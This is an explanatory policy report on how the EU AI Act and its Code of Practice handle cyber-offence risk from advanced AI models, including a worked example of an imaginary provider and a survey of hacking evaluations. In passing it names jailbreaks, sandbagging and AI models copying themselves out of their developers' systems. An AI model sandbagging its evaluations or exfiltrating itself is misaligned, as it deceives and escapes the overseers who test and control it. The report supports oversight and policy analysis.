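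NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act regulate the potential victims of cyberattacks and their suppliers. Say an attacker uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and then gets into its patient records. NIS2 governs how the hospital should have prepared, and the Cyber Resilience Act governs how the software's manufacturer should have dealt with the flaw. Criminal law applies to the attacker, though the police may not find them. None of these laws lets an authority ask the model's developer whether it knew the model could do this, or require it to add safeguards. The Cyber Resilience Act may apply to an AI product as a piece of software, but it would then cover whether the product itself is secure, not whether it can help someone attack other systems.

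Enforcing these laws may prevent more attacks than regulating models would, especially for organisations with poor security. But in July 2026 Virkkunen was still pressing member states to implement NIS2, and the Cyber Resilience Act will not apply in full until 11 December 2027. Open models may well have the hacking skills of today's best models before then.

There are also far fewer model providers than organisations to protect. If one provider stops its model from writing exploits for unvetted users, that helps everyone those users might attack, including a small clinic that never updates its software. This does nothing about models that people have already downloaded, so the clinic still needs someone to install updates to protect it from attacks using those models.

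### The July 2026 action plan

The Commission published its action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026, less than a month before it gained enforcement powers over model providers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*, member states and other EU institutions had been pressing for a strategy since April, when Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. European governments also worried that they would not have access to such models, and temporary US export controls added to this worry.

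The plan reflects both concerns. It warns that attackers could soon turn advanced AI against critical infrastructure, and it complains that providers, most of them outside Europe, decide who may use their best models for defence without explaining how they choose. Its main measures are:

- **Evaluation:** an EU capacity to test models, including their cyber capabilities, from 2027.
- **Access:** a "blueprint" for how providers can give European organisations controlled access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, due by the end of 2026.
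- **Practice:** a secure platform, also due by the end of 2026, where operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for defence.
- **Repairs:** a campaign that pairs important open-source projects with sponsors who can provide skilled people or AI tools, and a competition to develop AI that helps to fix vulnerabilities.

None of this gives providers new obligations. The platform is meant to assess whether a model is useful to defenders, which the European Commission explicitly separates from evaluating its compliance with the AI Act. The new evaluation capacity is closer to the AI Office's work because it would give providers the option of a European outside evaluator. The Commission also expects this capacity to contribute to the AI Office's regulatory function, according to its press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

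The plan is of limited use as evidence about the threat. The Commission measured nothing new for it and relied on AISI's research, reports by ENISA and CERT-EU (the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions), and industry figures. The plan also calls for large investments in European AI, which gave the Commission a reason to stress the threat. But the plan is good evidence of how the Commission thinks about hacking ability, which it considers dangerous in the wrong hands and also wants more Europeans to have.

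### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The Commission itself was soon attacked. It detected the attack on 22 October 2026, confirmed it four days later after an initial investigation, and took several applications offline, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) describes it as the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported.

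On 24 November, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. According to Martin's summary of the findings, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers used frameworks that security professionals had built to test their own defences. They combined these with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The frameworks were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the attackers' tools could do nothing that a typical attacker could not already do.

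Three weeks earlier, the same agency had given a different account. Software companies were fixing flaws in record numbers, and the maintainers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in a single month. Yet Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to look for old, known weaknesses and had not yet turned to the new ones. Martin's account gives no figures for the NCSC's November finding, so it is hard to judge how large the rise was or how much of it replaced attacks that would have happened anyway.

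This evidence supports the part of the Code's definition about lower barriers to entry better than the part about sophisticated attacks. Attackers are clearly using cheap, fast tools that make it easier to get started, but software that tries target after target until it finds an unprotected one is not very sophisticated. The evidence also reveals little about the most advanced models, which the systemic-risk rules are meant for. If attackers mostly use open models that are well behind the frontier, stricter duties for the leading providers will not stop them. Providers can still act against the illegal resellers by looking for accounts that resell access and closing them.

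In December, the NCSC became more worried about the best models. According to KBY Technologies, the agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" after AISI's test that they could break into some British company networks, mainly those with weak security. It also warned against reading too much into the result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the test network had no security team to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended.

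### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. If the company looks first, it can fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and the record number of fixes in 2026 suggests that software makers are using it well. On this view, treating hacking skill as a risk could do harm, because a provider that makes its model refuse security questions also turns away the people who fix vulnerabilities.

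Martin quotes Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, as concluding that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An exploit either works or doesn't, so an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and automated tools are good at tasks like that. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad fix can shut down the business as completely as an attack, so a person has to approve each step. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm.

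Chismon was writing about the present, and the NCSC is developing AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks. The balance between attackers and defenders may also depend on the software. AI could make software that is updated quickly safer than it has ever been, while software that is hard to update gets steadily more dangerous. A browser maker can use AI to find a flaw, fix it and send the update to most users within days, but a water company with twenty-year-old control equipment may have no update to install, however good the defenders' models are.

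Providers have to assess and reduce the systemic risk from a capability, but the capability itself is not banned, and they can reduce the risk without refusing every security question. The Code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. A provider can offer a model's full abilities to vetted defenders first and to the public later, perhaps with restrictions. This gives defenders a head start, but it only works if the provider chooses them well, and the Commission complains that European organisations cannot tell how providers choose.

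### Would basic security be enough?

According to the NCSC, good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Most of the activity is also "noisy", so it is easy to detect. If so, the cheapest remedy is to do what security experts have advised for years: install updates, use strong authentication and take unnecessary systems off the internet.

Many organisations have not followed this basic security advice, often without consequence, because nobody had time to look for their weaknesses. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI tool can find in minutes. The agency now wants organisations to update their internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, which would be hard for a small town hall. Good practices may also not be enough, since AISI's test network followed many of them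 and two models still broke in. Basic security will probably remain the best protection for any single organisation. The argument for regulating models as well is that a large share of organisations will not have it in time.

### Uncertain attribution

It is often unclear how much AI contributed to an attack. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson calling an attack on the Commission an "AI-generated cybercampaign". That phrase suggests that AI planned and ran the whole attack, but the spokesperson said only that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, and declined to name the tool or the attackers. Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified the tool as Artex, an open-source hacking framework. Even if that is right, Artex is not a model, and the Commission has not said which model Artex was using or how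 much of the work people did.

Classifying cyber offence as a systemic risk depends less on tracing AI's role in real attacks, because controlled tests can show what a model adds to an attacker's abilities. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will change how quickly and widely attackers work but not their goals, so AI-assisted attacks will often look like ordinary ones, but there will be more of them.

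To hold a provider responsible for its part in an attack, the AI Office would have to know which model the attackers used. The provider may be able to work this out from its account records if the attackers used its service, but there may be no records to check if they downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers.

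## What must the provider assess and report?

A company whose general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company does most of this work itself, including writing the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

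### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the AI Act gives these companies four duties, which Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* lists in shorter form:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures
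- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The article does not specify how much testing is enough, how many days count as "undue delay", or which attackers the provider must keep out. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills in many of these details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the chapter's ten commitments in full. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act.

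An imaginary company, Alder, shows how the chapter works. Its last model, Alder 1, could solve beginners' hacking exercises. Alder 2 looks much better at hacking, and the company wants to release it on 1 June 2027. On 4 January, Alder notifies the Commission that the model's training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP.

### The framework

Alder first needs a Safety and Security Framework, its standing rules for managing systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification (by 1 February) and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

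The framework sets out when Alder will run quick tests during development (each time the training compute doubles, for example), how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk requires. Alder must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in release decisions, and it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have already reached. That forecast could be very useful to the AI Office, which can't tell from a compute figure alone when a company expects its models to become dangerous.

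Under the Code, the framework must also name who oversees risk, who manages it, who monitors how the company manages it, and who assures the board that the arrangement works. To meet this requirement, Alder can, among other things, give a board committee oversight of risk and make sure that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for providers, identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

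Alder must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each review must list any times the company broke its own rules and explain why.

### Identifying and analysing the risk

The Code names cyber offence as a systemic risk, so Alder cannot leave it out. Alder also has to look for other risks and write scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, it might describe a gang using Alder 2 to break into hundreds of hospitals through one software flaw, and an untrained teenager using it to empty a company's bank account. The Code does not specify how many scenarios a provider needs.

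Alder then collects evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, expert interviews and the abilities of competing models. It tests Alder 2, works out how each scenario would lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

The estimate can be a number, such as a 1–5% chance per year of more than €100 million in damage. The Code also allows a word such as "moderate" or "critical", but a word is much harder to check. If Alder rates the hospital scenario "moderate" and a gang then shuts down forty hospitals, nobody can tell whether Alder made a bad estimate or was unlucky.

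### What makes a test good enough?

Before release, Alder's tests must meet three scientific standards. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting, which requires enough runs and a model that did not see the answers in training. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. To show this, Alder could document how its test network differs from a real company's. Reproducibility means others using the same data, code and conditions get consistent results.

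The elicitation requirements may matter more for hacking, because a model's success depends so much on its tools and the number of attempts. Alder's tests have to draw out at least as much capability as the attackers in its scenarios could. If the gang would give Alder 2 standard hacking software and a thousand attempts, a test with no tools and one attempt is not enough. Alder also has to minimise the risk of sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose.

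The people running the tests need suitable expertise, shown for example by a PhD, having developed a widely used test method, or three years' relevant work. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs that lower the scores. Where appropriate, they need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. The Code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods, so Alder should set aside a month for it before 1 June. The quick tests during development do not have to meet these standards.

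### How Alder sets its own risk tiers

The Code does not define a level of hacking skill that is too dangerous to release. Instead, every provider defines its own risk tiers. Alder might choose these:

| Tier | Alder 2 can... | Safeguards Alder requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | solve beginners' hacking exercises | Trained refusals, account monitoring |
| 2 | break into a poorly protected test network without help | The same, plus filters on inputs and outputs |
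| 3 | break into a well-protected test network in at least 20% of runs | The same, plus full hacking abilities only for vetted defenders |

Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also consider factors such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. If Alder 2 reached Tier 3, Alder would have to add a fourth. Providers may use another kind of criterion for some risks if tiers are unsuitable, but cyber offence requires tiers. Alder must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

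Suppose Alder 2 breaks into the well-protected network in 14% of runs. That seems to put it in Tier 2, but the Code requires a safety margin to allow for ability the tests missed and for improvements made after them. Suppose also that in the months after Alder 1 came out, users built better tools that raised its success rate by half. The same improvement would take Alder 2 from 14% to 21%, so Alder should treat it as a Tier 3 model. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't give a number, so a less cautious company might allow for an improvement of only a tenth, which gives 15.4%, and release the model with Tier 2 safeguards.

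Providers have even more discretion in setting the tiers. Alder could have started Tier 3 at 80%, or required weaker safeguards for it. The AI Office could object that such tiers are not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. But it would have to argue about what a success rate on a test network means for real hospitals, and there is little evidence on that. Two companies acting in good faith could also set different limits, so that one releases a model the other would have held back. A fixed limit for everyone would avoid this, but it would be tied to particular tests, which go out of date quickly.

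Alder has to follow the criteria it sets. If the risk is not acceptable under them, or soon won't be, Alder has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the identification and analysis.

### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards have to work against people who try to get around them, for example with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. They also have to suit how the provider releases the model. Alder plans to keep Alder 2 on its own servers, train it to refuse requests to attack organisations, filter its inputs and outputs, and give the full version only to vetted security companies. If Alder published the parameters instead, it would need a different argument for why the risk was acceptable.

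The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider has to test it. Alder's case for releasing a Tier 3 model depends almost entirely on its safeguards, so Alder should spend a lot of time trying to break them and consider how likely they are to become less effective later.

### Which thieves must the provider keep out?

Alder must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security must withstand. These must include the ten-person team with a €1 million budget described earlier. The Code assumes this team already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

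The Code requires providers to include "other expected threat actors", taking into account what their models can do, though it does not name foreign intelligence services. A government might well want a model that can break into well-protected networks, so Alder would struggle to justify omitting these services. Defending against them is much harder than stopping a team with €1 million.

The required measures include:

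- a register of every device and location where the company stores the parameters
- strong encryption of the parameters in storage and during transfer
- multi-factor authentication, with a check at least every six months of who has access
- background checks on people who might get access to the parameters
- sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems
- a security team that monitors alerts and responds to them

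Providers also have to harden the interfaces that people and software use to access the parameters, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. Copying it would take just over two hours at 100 megabytes per second, but more than nine days at one megabyte per second, which would give the security team time to notice.

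A provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to explain why in its Model Report. The security commitment ends when the provider publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. If open models trail the best ones by four to six months, as AISI has reported, Alder might have to guard Alder 2 under the Code for less than a year.

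Security has been a weak point for AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures for tracing the origin of content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model parameters.

### When is the Model Report due?

The provider must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, which is 1 June for Alder 2. If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, by 22 June. In that case, Alder must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risks.

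Even a report submitted on time can therefore arrive on release day, and with the extension the AI Office might not see the test results until three weeks after release. Because the Code has no approval step, companies can release models quickly, but the AI Office will usually find any mistakes after release.

In the report, Alder has to explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It also has to include:

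- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods, the scoring and how it elicited the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully elicited
- its safeguards and security measures, and the safeguards' limitations
- available reports from external evaluators
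- its plans for developing the model over the next six months

The copy for the AI Office must be unredacted, unless national security laws that apply to the provider require redactions. This exception could matter for hacking in particular, because if a provider's home government classified certain test results, the provider could leave out the ones the AI Office most needed. The public may get a summary without sensitive commercial information, but only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

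Alder must also keep the report up to date. If it later gives Alder 2 a tool for running programs on remote computers, and this materially changes what the model can do, Alder must repeat the full assessment and update the report before it releases the tool. It must send an update at least every six months while Alder 2 is among its most capable models on the market. Alder can skip this regular update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is no riskier than a model that already counts as safe under the Code.

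### Monitoring and serious incidents

After release, Alder must watch for signs that the risk is no longer acceptable. It might read hacking forums, analyse known malware or pay people who report ways around its safeguards. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it has on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, Alder may not retaliate against them for what they publish and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

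If something goes seriously wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

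The time runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, not from when the incident happened. Suppose attackers use Alder 2 to steal a hospital's patient records on 3 September, and Alder learns this from the police on 20 September. Its report is due by 25 September. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the deadline would be 22 September. Indirect involvement counts too, and Alder cannot wait for proof if it has good reason to suspect a link.

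The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. An attack that Alder stops in time is a "near miss" and has no reporting deadline, but it may be a reason to update the Model Report.

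### When must outsiders test the model?

The Code requires Alder to have qualified, independent external evaluators test Alder 2 before release, in addition to its own staff. The Code allows two exemptions from this requirement.

One exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other reason to expect more risk. Alder 2 is much better at hacking than Alder 1, so it does not qualify. A smaller, cheaper version released later might qualify, with Alder 2 as the reference. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as references, even if they never went through the Code's assessment. In that case, the new model adds little risk to what is already on the market, but nobody has shown under the Code that the reference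 model's risk was acceptable.

The other exemption applies if the provider cannot find suitable evaluators. Alder would have to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly contact any evaluators it found. If it still found none, it could go ahead without one, but it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, perhaps by widening its safety margin.

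Evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, and they must be able to keep information secure. Independent evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions.

### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a workshop report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should know the relevant field (such as hacking), have the skills to evaluate models for systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

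Participants gave the proposal positive feedback but also had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the written report. It describes the report's contents as its current views, which are not binding and may change as the field develops. Even so, a provider that hired an evaluator with a poor score would probably have to justify the choice.

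The scoring system is for evaluators that providers engage. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop explicitly excluded the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

Financial independence understandably needed clarifying. If a small company gets 60% of its income from Alder, it can hardly afford to lose Alder as a customer, even if its fee for an evaluation does not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. It would also rule out any payment or reward that depends on the findings.

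Conditions like these may not be enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors to evaluators can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example that the standard would allow, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation, and he also worries that he would lose future access if his report were critical. This second problem is especially hard to fix because the provider usually chooses who tests its next model.

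The AI Office plans another workshop for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the office asks who should grade these evaluators and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings. It also raises the idea of rotating individual evaluators and of cooling-off periods, which could deal with some of the job offers that worry Bak-Coleman.

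### Who signed the Code, and who did not?

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatures matters less than it might seem.

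Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not listed as signatories either.

A provider that has not signed the Code but whose model falls under Article 55 still has to show the Commission that it complies, through "alternative adequate means". It could use its own risk assessment and deadlines, but it would have to persuade the Commission that they satisfy the Act. If it took three weeks to report a cyberattack, the Commission could ask why that was not "undue delay" when signatories have five days. The Code is therefore likely to influence how the Commission judges companies that did not sign it.

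Signatories have a more predictable route and can build on their existing practices. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page describes a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how the company's practices align with the Code. This framework builds on OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework, its rules for evaluating and managing serious risks. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, also presents the company's safety and security work as in line with the EU framework. These are OpenAI's own descriptions and don't show whether the AI Office agrees.

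### Do providers mark their own work?

Alder writes the tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether to release the model. It also has a strong commercial interest in concluding that the risk is acceptable.

The main reply to this objection is that the AI Office reviews the provider's work. The Office receives the unredacted framework and the Model Report, and it can request further documentation and test the model itself. External evaluators can also send it information directly about their access and resources. A provider has more reason to be careful when it knows an expert will read its reasoning, and it risks being caught if it hides a bad result.

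How much this helps depends on how many samples the AI Office reads. If Alder 2 does something alarming in 1% of its test runs, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including one of those runs, whereas 300 have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, but somebody has to read them, and hacking runs can be very long. It also has to rely on Alder to pick the samples at random.

Outsiders have been able to review only the frameworks that companies publish, and the results are discouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. Many commitments were so vague that the reviewers could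 not easily predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. A poorly written framework also does not prove that a company is careless, but outsiders have little other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. It also finds that the frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

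The Code gives the AI Office grounds to demand improvements from a provider. It requires risk tiers to be measurable and the provider's framework to be state of the art, so the AI Office can ask why the provider lacks a practice its competitors have already adopted.

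## How is cyber-offence capability measured?

Testers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it tasks in an isolated computer environment and counting how many it completes. The score depends heavily on how they run the test, including which tools and how many attempts the model gets. The score also doesn't measure risk, because two models with the same score pose very different dangers if anyone can download one and only vetted defenders can use the other.

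### From a threat scenario to a score

A useful test starts from a specific harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, lists three such harms: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions.

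To damage a waterworks, for example, attackers would have to get into its office network, find a way from there to the machines that control the pumps, and act before anyone stopped them. OpenAI asks whether a model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that such an attack takes. To find out, testers build tasks that resemble the difficult steps, run the model on them repeatedly and record how often it succeeds. Someone then has to judge whether a model with that success rate makes an attack on a real waterworks more likely.

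A test result can be misread well before that final judgement. AISI built a simulated network called Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Its failure was therefore little evidence of how well it could attack industrial plants. A month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

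### What each kind of test measures

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from hacking competitions. The tester hides a string of text (the flag) in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to read the flag. These puzzles are cheap to run many times and easy to mark, because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. But each one tests a single skill, and there is always a solution to find, whereas a real target may not have one.

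Tests on real software are closer to what attackers do. Some give the model a publicly known flaw and ask for a working exploit. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks OpenAI uses, has 869 such challenges. Others give the model only a target and a goal. The targets in FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, have no planted weaknesses, so the model may have to find a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.

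A success on FrontierCyber is strong evidence of capability, since the targets are products people use. A failure is harder to interpret, because the target may not contain any flaw that even a very good human hacker could have found in the time allowed. These tests also mostly end with the break-in, so they don't show whether the model could then find the valuable data or stay in the network undetected for a month.

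Cyber ranges test whether a model can plan, remember what it has found and recover from mistakes. They are simulated company networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's early ranges were easy targets because they had a deliberate way in, no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms.

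None of these tests involves a human attacker. Researchers can measure how much a model helps people by running a controlled trial. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give everyone the same hacking tasks and let only one group use the model. The difference between the groups' success rates is called uplift. It bears directly on the Code's concern about models that make attacks easier to start, but measuring it takes a lot of people. If 10 of 40 volunteers succeed without the model and 16 of 40 succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +35 points, so the model might not have helped at all. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 9 to 21 points.

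Trials like this are slow, and the volunteers may be very different from a criminal gang. The trials also become less informative as models improve. If a model can carry out the whole attack from one instruction, the volunteers' skill hardly matters, and testing the model on its own produces much the same result for less money. The 2026 results described below all come from models working largely alone.

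### How small differences change the result

Small differences in skill matter more when an attack has many steps. If a model succeeds at each step of a ten-step task 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 97% per step, it completes the task 74% of the time. A small rise in a puzzle score, such as from 90% to 97%, can therefore double the number of attacks a model completes.

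AISI's results for The Last Ones show the same effect. Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the newer version did so in 6 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to about 98% would be enough to produce that change. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one that fails. Ten attempts are also too few to be sure that the model improved on this range at all. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and 6 in 10 with one between 26% and 88%.

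The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50). A tester who runs it only once will almost certainly see it fail, even though a gang that makes 50 attempts will probably get in.

A model can fail a task through bad luck or lack of skill, and comparing its results after one attempt and after several helps distinguish the two. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before Astra, solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If every failure had been bad luck, independent of the others, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%. So there were many tasks that Sol couldn't do, or could do only rarely,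 and a few more attempts would not have helped much.

A model that fails every test run may still be able to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 14% has just under a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 straight failures cannot rule out a rate of about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 runs without a success. A typical successful run on AISI's hardest range cost $168 with the newest model it tested, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000, and each could take most of a day.

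### Elicitation

The same model can score 5% or 92%, depending on whether the tester counts single attempts or the best of 50. Elicitation means choosing the conditions that bring out a model's full ability, and the number of attempts is only one of them. The model also needs suitable tools, enough tokens to think and act, and a scaffold, which is the software that lets it run commands and see the results. Refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can also hide some of its skill.

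How much elicitation is needed depends on the question an evaluation is meant to answer. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gave them a simple scaffold so that it could compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and success was still rising at that limit. A regulator who wants to know what a well-funded gang could achieve should use the results with the higher token limit and treat even those as a minimum.

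OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could develop an attack on a widely used browser. The model had web access, its highest reasoning effort and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The company's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas, so that the test would measure only the model's skill. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts then discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so the result did not yet show that Astra could attack the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours.

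Testers can also make a task easier than it would be for an attacker. ExploitBench, another of OpenAI's benchmarks, gives the model a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it. An attacker could realistically have this information when targeting organisations that are slow to install updates, but it would make the benchmark far too easy as a test of finding new flaws.

### The joint testing exercise of July 2025

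The AI Office has had some practice with these choices. In July 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. The European Commission took part, along with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, did not take part, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

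In the third joint testing exercise, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The AI Office, the UK and Australia ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The AI Office also helped to analyse the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the models did.

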